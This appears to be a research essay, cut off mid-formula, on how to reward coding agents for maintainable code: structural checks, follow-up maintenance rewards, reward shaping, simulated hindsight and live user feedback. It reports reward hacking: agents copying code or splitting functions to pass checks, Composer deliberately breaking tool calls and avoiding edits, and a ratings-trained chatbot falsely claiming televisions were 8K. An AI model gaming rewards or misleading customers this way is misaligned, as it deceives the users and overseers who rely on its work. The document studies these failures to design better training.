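A grader can check for a shortcut specific to the task, instead of counting faults that apply to any program. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 21 small C++ projects with a change request, hidden tests of behaviour and a hidden check of structure. Each change can be made in a maintainable way or through a tempting shortcut that produces the same behaviour.

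In one project, the agent has to extend a function that adds two numbers, supporting more numeric types at each of three steps. Most agents copied the function for each type. The copies pass all the tests but fail the structural check, which requires one general version for all types so that a new type doesn't need another copy. In another project, the agent has to accept search filters typed as a line of text, and the structural check looks for signs that the agent duplicated the project's existing code for checking filters.

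Zhu and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model and set-up, which gave 483 results. Of these, 36.2% passed both the tests and the structural check, and 13.3% (64) passed the tests but failed the structural check. By these figures, about 27% of the solutions that passed the tests had the wrong structure. This proportion is uncertain, because a table in the same paper lists only 32 such results, which would make it about 15%.

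Structural checks give a definite result and identify the fault, which makes them attractive as a reward. But someone has to write one for each task and decide in advance which future change matters. Four copies of a one-line function do almost no harm if no fifth type is ever added. The checks can also be crude. The one for filters searches the agent's code for particular function names and repeated pieces of text, and Zhu and colleagues present these only as signals that make sense within that project. They tested each check against good solutions, shortcuts and near misses, but did not train an agent against it. A model trained on thousands of such tasks could learn to write the same duplicate code in a form the search does not match.

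### Feedback during the attempt

Metrics can also guide an agent while it works, without training. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) measured the changed functions after each turn in which an agent edited code. They sent the agent a list of those with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 and asked it to bring them under the limit. A control group received the same reminder without the measurements.

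On SlopCodeBench, complexity feedback almost eliminated erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with complexity above 10. With the reminder alone, erosion was 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash, and with complexity feedback both fell to nearly zero. The reminder had some effect by itself and accounted for most of Claude Haiku 5.5's improvement.

Much of the reduction in erosion came from splitting functions. A function with 19 decision points has a complexity of 20. If an agent splits it into three functions with complexities of 7, 7 and 8, its contribution to erosion drops to zero, but a developer who needs to understand the behaviour still has to follow all 19 decisions, now in three places. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use functions back into the code that called them, between 8% and 18% of the difference in erosion remained for three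 of the four models on SlopCodeBench. Total branching fell by 14% to 21% for these three, so some of the code also became simpler.

No model's pass rate on hidden tests changed detectably. On SlopCodeBench, the pooled estimate for agents that received feedback on both complexity and test coverage was a drop of 1.7 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +0.1, and one analysis by Chapados and colleagues suggests a small real drop. They expect simpler code to help in larger codebases but acknowledge that current benchmarks are too short to show it.

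The agents in this experiment split functions because a message asked them to keep the complexity of each one under a limit. This suggests that a model trained with a reward for meeting that limit would have a stronger reason to split functions, and no reason to simplify anything once every function was under the limit.

A language model can also judge each step of the work. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance had a grading model choose among several possible next actions, using criteria such as how much information an action would yield and whether it avoided needless errors. They then trained an agent on the resulting attempts that passed the tests, which improved its pass rate and reduced wasted steps. This method does little about latent debt, because an orderly attempt can still end in a shortcut like the shop's.

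### How well a grader can predict later costs

Gagar's grader can run code, so if it flagged a possible problem, it could test the shop's import against a failing database, which a fixed metric cannot do. It can only estimate harm that depends on later events, such as an outage or the next request.

Training also makes the model use more of any shortcut the grader regularly overlooks, because patches that use it keep full credit while others lose some. Comparing patches doesn't prevent this when every passing attempt in a group takes the same shortcut, because the grader has no better patch to compare them with. If all four passes in a group of eight swallow the exception and the grader ties them in the middle tier, they all get a factor of 0.85, and the rescaling returns each to exactly 0.5.

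A grader can also look reliable and still be a bad source of reward. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained models to read the log of an attempt and predict whether its patch would pass the tests. Two of these graders raised success by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when they picked the best of several attempts. When their scores were used as rewards, one grader produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The grader that caused the collapse was worse at separating good attempts from bad ones in general, and its scores matched the real chance of success much less closely. Gagar depends less on such scores because the tests still decide which attempts pass, but its quality tiers rely on the same kind of judgement.

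Shum and colleagues could find this out because they had test results showing which attempts had actually succeeded. They also needed many of these labels, since a grader trained on 500 examples had seven times the calibration error of one trained on 100,000. No comparable labels exist for training or checking a grader of latent debt. Its criteria come from what experienced developers believe makes code hard to maintain, and Dong and colleagues say only that their grader's accuracy is good. Finding out whether a patch that scored 4.03 is easier to maintain than one that scored 3.70 would require a person or another agent to do the later work on the code.

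## Adding later maintenance to the training task

Training could include the later work that a grader can only guess at. After the agent submits a patch, the trainers would keep the repository, have an agent carry out a new request on it, and adjust the patch's reward based on the result. A search of published work found no coding agent trained this way, so this design is a proposal, though researchers have tried several of its parts separately. Another remedy, which requires less work, is to simulate the consequences of an answer before anyone judges it. One group has tested that on shopping advice, but not on code.

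### How a follow-up reward would work

One round of training would have five steps.

1. The agent makes a group of attempts at a task, and the usual tests decide which ones pass.
2. The trainers save the repository that each passing attempt leaves behind. Failed attempts get a reward of 0 and go no further.
3. A second agent, the maintainer, opens each saved repository in a fresh session and carries out a follow-up task. It does not see the first agent's log.
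4. Tests score the follow-up. They cover the new request, the original request and older behaviour.
5. The result adjusts the reward for the original patch, and the update changes only the first agent.

The simplest reward of this kind is

R = P × (1 − β + βF)

Here P is 1 if the original patch passed and 0 if it did not, F is the share of follow-up runs that succeeded, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the follow-up runs count.

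Multiplying by P prevents a broken patch from earning a reward when a capable maintainer later repairs it. *FC-SWE* avoids a similar mistake with retries by giving each attempt only its own test result. If an agent fails and then succeeds on a second try, giving both attempts the final result would reward the rejected patch.

The maintainer should stay the same throughout training. Otherwise F would rise as the maintainer improved, even if the patches got no better, and two agents trained together might settle on a style that only they find easy to read. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) uses a similar separation to evaluate agents. It restores the state that one trained agent reached and lets another continue from there, without telling it which agent came before. Testing all four pairings of two starting agents and two finishing agents shows how much each contributes to success.

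In the shop's case, the follow-up task might be a morning report that lists every order the import missed and why. The careful patch already logs the rows it skips, so the maintainer can build on the log. The patch that swallows every exception keeps no record, so the maintainer has to notice this and rewrite the error handling. If the follow-up task were instead to add a field for gift messages, it would go equally well on both patches, so the reward would not penalize the shortcut.

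### Subtracting the result on reference code

Some follow-up tasks are hard on any code. With β = 0.5, a passing patch earns 0.95 if 90% of its follow-up runs succeed and only 0.55 if 10% do, even if the developers' own code would have done no better. The simple reward would then reinforce success less in projects with hard futures. The paired version corrects for this by running the same follow-up tasks on reference code, usually the developers' fix:

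R = P × (1 + β(F − F_ref))

A patch that is as easy to build on as the reference keeps a reward of exactly 1. The reward is based on the same comparison that Pan et al. and Patel et al. used to measure agent code.

Subtracting F_ref does not affect how training compares two passing patches in the same group if both face the same follow-up tasks, because F_ref is the same for both and cancels. It changes only how much a pass is worth relative to a failure. This limits the damage from a poor reference, because a maintainer that has memorized the developers' code from its early training would raise F_ref equally for every passing patch. Trainers should also measure F_ref once for each follow-up task and reuse it, since measuring it again for every attempt would add random noise to each reward.

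### The closest published systems

Several systems use later outcomes or sequences of changes in training, but none rewards the author of a patch for how the next task goes.

In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), an agent attempts a task, the system edits a playbook of advice based on the attempt, and an agent tries again with the new playbook. The edit receives the later attempt's reward. The first attempt is still trained on its own reward, so a poor later result does not lower that reward.

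In *GitHarness*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a model on tasks in which the user changes the requirements over several turns, and part of its reward depends on whether the final product is correct. The trained model only works out what the user currently wants and which earlier version of the work to resume from. A separate agent, which the training does not change, writes the code.

*WEAVE* (2026) builds training tasks from the history of real software projects, in which some parts of a task depend on others. Its reward gives credit for fixing tests, for making progress that respects those dependencies, and for solving the whole task, and it subtracts a penalty for regressions. All four terms come from running tests on the single patch the agent submitted.

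Other work trains models on later rounds without rewarding earlier rounds for how the later ones turn out. The benchmark *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) keeps one container and one agent session open through several rounds of requests, and after each round tests every requirement still in force. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) added recordings of such multi-round work to a model's training examples. On a later version of the benchmark, the model's score for completing requests in sequence before its first failure rose from 18.4 to 21.0, but only to 18.8 when the recordings came from sessions without test feedback after each round. Practice at continuing existing work therefore seems to help when each round is followed by test feedback, but it improves the model's maintenance of existing code more than its first patch.

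A small precedent comes from code review. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) trains a model to write comments on proposed changes. For one of the two rewards, a language model edits the code according to the comment, and the reward depends on how closely that edit matches the one developers made. The comment is scored on the work that follows it, as a patch would be under the proposal.

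In their August 2026 survey, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues found that such agents are still evaluated largely on the outcomes of individual tasks.

### How many follow-up runs it takes

Whether a follow-up succeeds depends partly on luck. Suppose the maintainer succeeds 55% of the time on one patch and 45% of the time on another. With one run on each, the better patch scores higher 30% of the time and lower 20% of the time, and the rest are ties.

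The standard formula for comparing two success rates near 50% gives the number of runs needed on each patch to tell them apart reliably:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / d²

d is the difference between the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a difference of 10 points, d is 0.1 and n is about 392. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

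| Difference in follow-up success | Where it comes from | Runs on each patch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | Invented: 75% against 25% | about 12 |
| 10 points | Invented: 55% against 45% | about 392 |
| 5.6 points | Pan and colleagues, all agent code | about 1,250 |
| 5 points | Patel and colleagues, code that passed regression tests | about 1,570 |
| 1.1 points | Pan and colleagues, code that passed earlier tests | about 32,400 |

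In a training run described in *SWE-MILE*, the model generated text for an average of 327 seconds per attempt. At that rate, 392 follow-up runs for a single patch would take about 36 hours of generation.

Giving both patches the same varied set of follow-up tasks would reduce the number needed to detect a difference, because a hard task tends to fail on both. In the experiments by Patel and colleagues, the outcomes on the two versions differed in only about 18% of pairs, while unrelated runs with pass rates near 50% would differ in about half. At 18%, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 140 different follow-up tasks, and few patches have that many sensible ones.

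Training needs far fewer runs per patch because it doesn't have to judge any single patch. Each update sums the advantages of many attempts, so good luck on one shortcut is likely to be offset by bad luck on another. One follow-up run on each of 392 careful patches and 392 shortcuts, drawn from hundreds of tasks, is about as reliable a test of whether shortcuts hurt later work as 392 runs on each of two patches.

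Together AI's recipe makes 512 attempts for each update. If half of them pass, each update would yield 256 follow-up results. Detecting a 10-point difference would then take about three updates if half the passing patches were shortcuts, and about nine if only a tenth were. By comparison, the training run in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* went through its 1,700 tasks about once, in 108 rounds of attempts and 216 updates. These estimates assume that shortcuts hurt later work equally everywhere and that most groups contain both shortcuts and sound patches. If every passing attempt in a group swallows the exception, and each gets one follow-up run, the differences between their results are only noise.

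Averaging works for habits that recur across many patches, like swallowing exceptions. But a design mistake peculiar to one project appears too rarely for its effect to stand out from random variation between runs. Even with averaging, detecting a difference of 1.1 points would take tens of thousands of follow-up runs.

### What the runs cost

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, notes that each reward for a coding agent already requires starting a sandbox and running tests after tens to hundreds of commands. Partly for this reason, its run used only about 4,000 tasks. A follow-up maintenance task adds another complete attempt. If half the original attempts pass, each passing patch gets one follow-up run, and follow-ups are about as long as the original tasks, the model does about 50% more work. With four follow-up runs per passing patch, the total work triples.

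Rerunning old tests takes much less compute than having a model do follow-up maintenance. In the *SWE-MILE* run, the final tests took 8.9 seconds, about a thirty-seventh of the time the model spent generating an attempt. Tests also run on CPUs, which are often idle during training, while a maintainer model needs the same GPUs as the agent being trained. Trainers should therefore rerun the tests from earlier changes first and use follow-up tasks to find the maintenance problems that those tests don't cover.

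The follow-up reward must also be large enough to offset the shortcut's higher pass rate. With the earlier pass rates of 60% and 50%, the average penalty on a passing shortcut had to exceed a sixth of the value of a pass. In the paired version, a 10-point drop in follow-up success produces an average penalty of 0.1β, so β would have to exceed 1.67, and one later change would count for more than the original task. Adding up several follow-ups is easier to defend. If each counts as much as the original task and has the same 10-point drop, two are enough, and most projects have far more than two later changes.

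Choosing the follow-up tasks well could reduce the number of runs needed more than any change to the statistics. Suppose one in five likely requests directly involves the shop's error handling, and the shortcut lowers success on that request from 75% to 25%, while the other four go equally well on both patches. The average drop is 10 points, which takes 392 runs to detect. Detecting the drop on the error-handling request alone takes about 12. The trainers can then multiply the measured drop by one fifth so that they don't penalize the shortcut too heavily. But someone has to know which request the shortcut affects and how common it is, and finding that out is harder than running the tasks.

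### Assigning the cost to the right step

A follow-up reward still gives every step of the first attempt the same advantage. The shop's agent might have read the right files, reproduced the crash and written a good test before adding the two harmful lines. A low follow-up reward would discourage those useful steps along with the harmful lines. Two older ideas from reinforcement learning address this problem, and they affect the total reward differently.

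RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2018, redistributes a delayed reward over the steps that led to it. The method, called return decomposition, trains a model g to predict an episode's final return from the steps so far. Each step then receives the change in the prediction:

r′_t = g(steps up to t) − g(steps up to t − 1)

The changes in prediction add up to the prediction for the whole episode, and a correction for the remaining error makes them add up to the actual return. For a follow-up reward, the model would read the log of the first attempt and predict how well the maintainer will do. If the predicted success is 0.6 before the agent writes the two lines and 0.4 after, those lines receive −0.2, and the careful reading before them is not penalized.

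The predictor would be hard to train because it needs many follow-up results, and one run per patch gives noisy labels. At 327 seconds per follow-up run, collecting 100,000 labels, the number Shum and colleagues used for their best-calibrated grader, would take about 9,000 hours of model generation. But once trained, the predictor could also score new patches directly, as an estimate of the terminal value.

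Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, leaves the delayed reward in place and adds small rewards along the way. It assigns each state a potential Φ, a number for how promising the state is, and pays the agent for changes in it:

extra reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

With γ = 1, the extra rewards in an episode add up to the final potential minus the initial one, because the intermediate potentials cancel. Attempts at the same task start from the same state, so if the potential is set to zero when the episode ends, every attempt receives the same total extra reward. This shaping can help the agent find good behaviour sooner, but it cannot change which behaviour is best.

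Rewarding the level of a potential has no such guarantee. *ViStep-RL* (2026) trains agents that act on images. They succeeded on 25.8% of one set of tasks when rewarded for the change in progress, but on 22.6% when rewarded at every step for their current level of progress, because they kept receiving credit for progress they had already made.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, gave a coding agent a bonus of 0.1 for each correctly formatted command and a penalty of 2 for never submitting, so 20 correct commands cancelled the penalty. When they added the bonuses directly, the share of attempts that the agent finished fell from 47.6% to 1.4% over 100 training steps. When they gave the bonuses only if the main reward cleared a threshold, the share rose to 93.8% by step 75. But the agent still solved only one of the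 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified (0.2%).

*SWE-MILE*, from September 2026, applies potential differences to coding agents. Its potential has two parts. The first, with a weight of 0.05, measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found and read. The second, with a weight of 0.2, depends on tests:

Φ_tests = p − 0.1 × [any regression] − 0.5b

Here p is the share of target tests that now pass, b is the share of regression tests that now fail, and the bracket is 1 if any regression test fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose an edit fixes two of four target tests and breaks one of 100 regression tests. Φ_tests rises from 0 to 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.395, so the edit earns 0.2 × 0.395, or about 0.08. Repairing the regression later earns about 0.02, the same amount that breaking it lost, so an agent gains nothing overall by breaking a test in order to fix it.

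After each edit, tests run on a copy of the repository in a second sandbox while the agent continues working, so the extra testing delayed each attempt by only about two seconds. The method also passes part of each milestone's credit back to earlier steps, because a good edit often depends on an earlier search. The model trained this way solved 63.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% with ordinary GRPO, and took 82 turns per attempt instead of 114. Removing the milestone credit lowered the success rate to 59.4%.

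All of these milestones lie inside one task. Every passing attempt ends with all the target tests passing and no regressions, so its test potential ends at 1. The shop's two patches would collect the same total from the tests, and the files the agents read could make a difference of at most 0.05 before credit is passed back. *SWE-MILE* gives better information about how an agent reached a passing patch, but its reward has no term for the work the patch causes later.

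Trainers also could not simply add a follow-up result as one more milestone after the patch, because *SWE-MILE*'s backward credit starts at a fifth of the milestone's value and shrinks by a tenth with every step. An action ten steps before a milestone receives about 7% of its value, and an action 80 steps before receives less than a hundredth of one percent. The penalty for a failed follow-up would therefore fall on the last few steps of the original session and barely affect anything earlier. A RUDDER-style predictor avoids this because it assigns credit to the step where the forecast changed, however far back that was.

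### Judging an answer after its simulated consequences

Follow-up tasks require real work on the code. A simulation can instead show an evaluator the likely consequences of an answer before asking for a judgment. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this on chatbots that advise people on products, restaurants and online courses. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a chatbot for answers that people rate highly. Ratings given at the end of a conversation reflect how well the customer expects things to turn out, and the chatbot can influence those expectations.

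Liang and colleagues express the problem with two values, the benefit the customer eventually gets (U) and the real state of the world (s), such as which televisions have an 8K screen.

foresight value = average of U, with s drawn from what the customer believes after the conversation

hindsight value = average of U, with s drawn from a model of the world that has not seen the conversation

Under the first, a chatbot can raise its score by making the customer too optimistic, but under the second, its claims do not affect the forecast of the outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the forecast comes from the chatbot's own model and contains mistakes, because the chatbot still cannot shift those mistakes in its favour.

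In the shopping experiment, the chatbot had a table of the price and eight features of each of three products, and the customer had to ask the chatbot about them. Buying nothing gave the customer a utility of 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature gave −1. Otherwise, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who needs an 8K television and pays $1,000 for one when the cheapest costs $800 gets 0.8. A customer who buys a 4K set after hearing that it was 8K gets −1.

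A larger language model played the customer and the evaluator. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell and eventually became negative. The trained chatbot told one customer that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. In the other version, the simulated customer gave a rating only after buying the product and learning whether it met the requirement. Utility rose throughout training and became positive.

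A study with 200 people found the same pattern.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the relevant one for an end-of-task reward. People could not tell the two chatbots apart at the point when they would usually be asked to rate them.

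### What carries over to code

Whoever judges a patch should still see some of its consequences rather than rely on the agent's account of it. In the case Redwood Research reported, a reviewer who read only the model's summary might have accepted the unfinished conversion, but would have rejected it after seeing that the program still ran its old code.

However, the argument that the chatbot cannot influence the forecast does not apply to coding agents. The simulation can ignore the chatbot's conversation because a television's resolution is the same whatever the chatbot says about it. A coding agent's answer is the code itself, and the future depends on that code. A language model that predicts how well a patch will hold up to later changes has to read the patch, including its names and comments, so training could teach the agent to write code that sounds robust whether or not it is.

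Running the code closes much of this gap. A language model could invent an event, such as a database refusing connections halfway through an import, and a sandbox could run the patch to show what happens. A reassuring comment in the code has no effect on whether the orders are saved. To keep the comparison fair, the trainers would run the same events on every passing patch in the group. Otherwise a patch could win because the model didn't think of the event that breaks it.

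Simulating an event also makes the penalty depend less on luck than waiting for a real one. If training waited for the shop's database to fail, most of the shortcuts would go unpenalised. A sandbox can cause the failure every time, measure the loss and multiply it by the 5% chance of a failure, so that every such shortcut is penalised by its expected loss of 0.2. But the trainers have to estimate that 5%. If they put it at 1%, the penalty falls to 0.04 and training still favours the shortcut.

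The shopping experiments also had one decision and one outcome, which the simulation could look up in the product table. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not be enough for processes with many stages. Software maintenance is one of these. A sandbox can show what happens when a database fails, but finding out how well a developer will later understand a tangled function requires a person or a model to try changing it, which brings back the extra work of follow-up tasks.

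### Futures that nobody wrote

Both remedies penalize a defect only if it causes problems in the future changes that someone wrote or sampled. The blog post *What AI coding benchmarks don't measure* makes this objection to evaluations, which "can only test future changes they already know to ask for". The objection applies more strongly to training, because a model trained on a set of changes will adapt to whatever that set leaves out.

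One way to get follow-up tasks is to have a language model write them. Wang's *MaintainCoder* does this for its benchmark, MaintainBench, which it builds from generated changes to a program's requirements. Such requests are varied and easy to produce, but they may differ from what software users ask for. The agent in training is also a language model, so it may easily anticipate them.

A project's history provides real maintenance requests. But the developers wrote the tests for those requests against their own earlier code, so the tests can require names that the agent's code lacks, as they did for Pan and colleagues. A reward based on such tests would teach the agent to guess the developers' choices. To avoid this, the tests would have to check only behaviour, through parts of the program that the original task had specified. An agent that saw a project's later versions in its early training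 may also remember the changes it is asked to make.

How much the gaps in the sampled requests matter depends on what the agent learns from the requests it sees in training. It might learn a general habit, such as handling each error separately, which would also help with requests nobody sampled. Or it might learn to prepare only for the kinds of request it has seen, for example by adding a configuration option wherever the maintainer is likely to need one. If the reward counts only whether follow-ups succeed, an unneeded option lowers it by almost nothing, and the code could become more elaborate without becoming easier to maintain. Reducing the reward for each token the maintainer uses would help, since the maintainer has to read the extra code.

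The evidence is indirect and mixed. Liang and colleagues trained their chatbots only on shopping and then gave them general tests of honesty. On one benchmark's test of invented facts, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with simulated hindsight and fell slightly, to 0.43, with immediate ratings. Some of the honesty therefore transferred beyond the simulated futures. In the "Alice" and "Bob" experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, by contrast, what the model learned under one label did not carry over to the other, though they had built the model to allow such transfer.

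An experiment could show whether a coding agent trained with follow-up requests writes code that is easier to change in general. Trainers would use feature requests and bug fixes as follow-ups during training and hold back another kind of change, such as moving the project to a new version of a library. They would then compare the agent's patches with those of a copy trained on tests alone, using only tasks that both solved. If a fixed maintainer found the library upgrade easier on the first agent's code, that agent would have learned something that applies beyond the kinds of request used in training. If its code was easier to work with only for feature requests and bug fixes, the reward would still miss defects that make other kinds of change harder.

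## Learning from what happens to code in use

Once people use an agent's code, they make real follow-up requests and run into outages, so nobody has to invent them. A company that runs a coding agent can record how people respond to the agent's work and train the next version on those responses. Most responses come within an hour, though, and problems that appear weeks later are much harder to train on.

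### How Cursor trains on its users' reactions

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and Composer is the company's own coding model. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains Composer on live use. One cycle takes about five hours:

1. The current version of Composer works for real users, and the editor records how they respond.
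2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training procedure uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights.
4. The new version runs through a set of benchmarks, including Cursor's own CursorBench, in case it has become worse in some unexpected way.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and its sessions supply the data for the next cycle.

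The main advantage of training on real use is that the user does not have to be simulated. A container reproduces a computer well, but simulating the person who oversees and redirects the agent introduces errors. The short cycle also keeps the data *on-policy*, meaning that it comes from the model being trained, or nearly the same model. Jackson and colleagues found the signal noisy even with on-policy data and needed large batches to make progress.

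To measure the effect, Cursor ran an A/B test involving Composer 1.5, in which different users got different versions of the model at the same time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (time to respond) | −10.3% |

The first row measures *persistence*, whether an agent's edit is still in the codebase after some interval. The post does not say how long that interval was, how many users took part, or whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. All three measures improved, but the gains in persistence and satisfaction are small, and it is hard to say more without margins of error.

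### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. To read a file or run a command, the model has to write a tool call in a set format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, and Composer learned to write broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. If a success scores +1 and a failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success averages −0.4, while a discarded example counts as 0, so breaking the call is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

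In the second, subtler exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it had not written. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became the worse option. The share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

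Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use because real users complain, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. That is fair for these two exploits, since a falling edit rate shows up on a chart within days. Like the broken tool calls, a latent defect goes unpenalized because its bad outcome never enters the reward, but that outcome doesn't show up on a chart either.

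### What users can judge within an hour

Most sessions are short, so Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects this to change as agents work for longer in the background and users return every few hours or less often. Feedback would be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging a finished piece of work. The reward window would grow to perhaps a day, which is still far too short for the shop's import.

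A developer at the shop would run the import on the file with the malformed date, see it finish and ask for the gift-message field. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, explain that when Cursor compares versions of the software around the model, it uses a language model to judge from the user's reply whether the user was satisfied. Moving on to the next feature counts as a strong sign that the agent did its job, and pasting in an error report counts as a reliable sign that it did not. By this standard, the careful patch and the patch that swallows every exception would both count as successes.

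Users see some things that tests miss. A large experiment by the Qwen Team gives an idea of what these are and how much a model can learn from them.

### Training on engineers' replies

The user-feedback experiment in the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon*, published in June 2026, used the team's labelled conversations between Alibaba's engineers and a coding assistant. A language model called Qwen-Plus acted as the judge, labelling each round of a conversation by how the user replied to the assistant's work. "No, revert it" counted as an explicit rejection, and restating the same requirement in other words counted as an implicit one. The judge had to quote the user's message as evidence, record separately whether the complaint was fair, and choose "neutral" when in doubt.

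Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the rounds were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. People seldom praise an assistant that has done what they asked. The labels look consistent, since 60.8% of rounds in failed conversations were negative, compared with 7.6% in successful ones, but the same judge also decided which conversations had failed.

The team then compared three ways of training on this data. The first was ordinary imitation of everything the assistant had written, which scored 41.8% averaged over three benchmarks. The second was also imitation, but with a weight of 1.2 on approved work and 0.8 on rejected work, and it scored 44.4%. Rejected work still contains a lot of competent programming, and the score was sensitive to its weight. Lowering the weight to 0.5 reduced the score to 35.1%, and leaving out rejected work altogether gave 37.2%.

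The third method, Span-KTO, pushes the model away from rejected work instead of merely imitating it less. For each stretch of approved or rejected output, it computes how much more likely that output has become since training began:

r = Σ_t [log π(y_t) − log π_ref(y_t)]

Here y_t is a token, π is the model in training and π_ref is the model before training. The method compares r with a running average z. The loss falls as r rises above z for approved stretches and as r drops below z for rejected ones. For neutral stretches, the method uses ordinary imitation.

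Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. It scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation. The largest gain was on Aone-bench, an internal Alibaba benchmark, where the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Outsiders cannot run Aone-bench, and since the training conversations also came from inside the company, some of the gain may reflect familiarity with how its engineers work. All five benchmarks measure performance on the task at hand, so the experiment shows that users' replies make an agent more capable, but not whether they make its code easier to maintain.

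Some of the complaints do concern maintenance. One engineer asked why the agent had not used a method written for exactly that purpose. Such duplication passes every test but makes the code harder to maintain later. This complaint's category, doing things nobody asked for, made up 6.3% of the negative rounds. But half of the conversations ended within three rounds and 90% within eight. If the user doesn't notice a latent defect in that time, the judge will usually label the round neutral or positive, and training will then teach the model to imitate it.

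### What a delay of weeks does to the data

If a company waited 28 days to see how each patch turned out and produced a checkpoint every five hours, about 134 new versions of the model (28 × 24 / 5) would appear before the results came in. The results would describe an outdated model, so training might penalize a fault that later versions had already dropped, while a new fault would go unpenalized for a month.

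A standard correction for old data multiplies each old attempt's contribution by the probability that the current model would produce it, divided by the probability that the old model would. For long attempts, this ratio becomes useless. If each of 1,000 tokens is just 1% less likely under the current model, the ratio is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. A coding agent's attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so a few attempts would end up with nearly all the weight.

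Methods like Span-KTO tolerate old data better because they already train on logs. The Qwen Team describe current uses of feedback as mostly passive and offline, with signals extracted from past conversations and used in a later round of training. A lab that trains a new model every few months could use month-old outcomes without much trouble. Cursor could do the same alongside its five-hour cycle, but old data would be hardest to use as a reward inside that cycle.

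A harder problem is that recent code has had little time to fail. Researchers who predict which changes to a program will introduce defects have studied this for years. In *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Cabral, Minku and colleagues measured how long defects took to come to light in ten open-source projects. The delays ranged from one day to 4,210 days (about 11.5 years) and differed widely between projects.

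| Project | Changes that introduced a defect | A quarter of defects found within | Half found within | Three quarters found within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, a code editor | 23% | 2 days | 15 days | 139.5 days |
| Nova, part of the cloud software OpenStack | 25% | 20 days | 97 days | 268 days |
| Spring Integration, a Java library | 27% | 75 days | 416.5 days | 1,030 days |

In nine of the ten projects, at least half of the defects were still unknown after 28 days. The true delays are probably longer, since the figures leave out defects that nobody had found when the data ended. The data cover human developers' work up to early 2018, so the delays may differ for agents' code.

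Cabral and colleagues handle the delay with a waiting time. They label a change defective as soon as someone finds a defect in it, and clean after 90 days without one. If a defect turns up later, they change the label and train the predictor on the example again. Waiting longer makes the labels more accurate, but by then the project may have changed so much that the labels are misleading. Ninety days suits a predictor trained on one project, but for a model released every five hours, the same wait is a lag of 432 versions.

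### What persistence, reverts and incidents measure

Heule and Katz measure a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. The rate falls if users have to rewrite the agent's code or ask the agent to fix something. A company could track this rate for as long as it liked.

But code also stays because nobody reads it or because people are afraid to change it. Fear may keep a function with 92 paths in place for years. Unread code is becoming more common. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* newsletter, using Cursor's own data, reports that the share of Cursor developers who let agents commit code without checking it themselves rose from 10% to around 40% in a single month. Suppose that people remove 30% of the shortcuts they read, and that unread shortcuts always stay. If people read 90% of edits, 73% of shortcuts persist. If they read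 60%, 82% persist, although the code is no better. An A/B test guards against this because both groups of users have the same habits, but a rise in persistence from one month to the next is weak evidence that the code has improved.

Deletion is also an ambiguous sign of code quality. Teams throw away good prototypes and drop features that customers didn't want, and well-separated code is easier to replace than tangled code.

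Reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) and incidents such as outages look like stronger evidence, but they are rare. Suppose users revert 1% of careful patches and 2% of shortcuts within a month. By the formula used for follow-up runs, telling the two apart takes about 2,300 patches of each kind. A company with many users has those within hours, which is a real advantage over follow-up tasks. The size of the penalty is a bigger obstacle. If shortcuts initially succeed 60% of the time and careful work 50%, as before, a charge c on each revert reverses selection only if

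0.6 × 0.02c − 0.5 × 0.01c > 0.1

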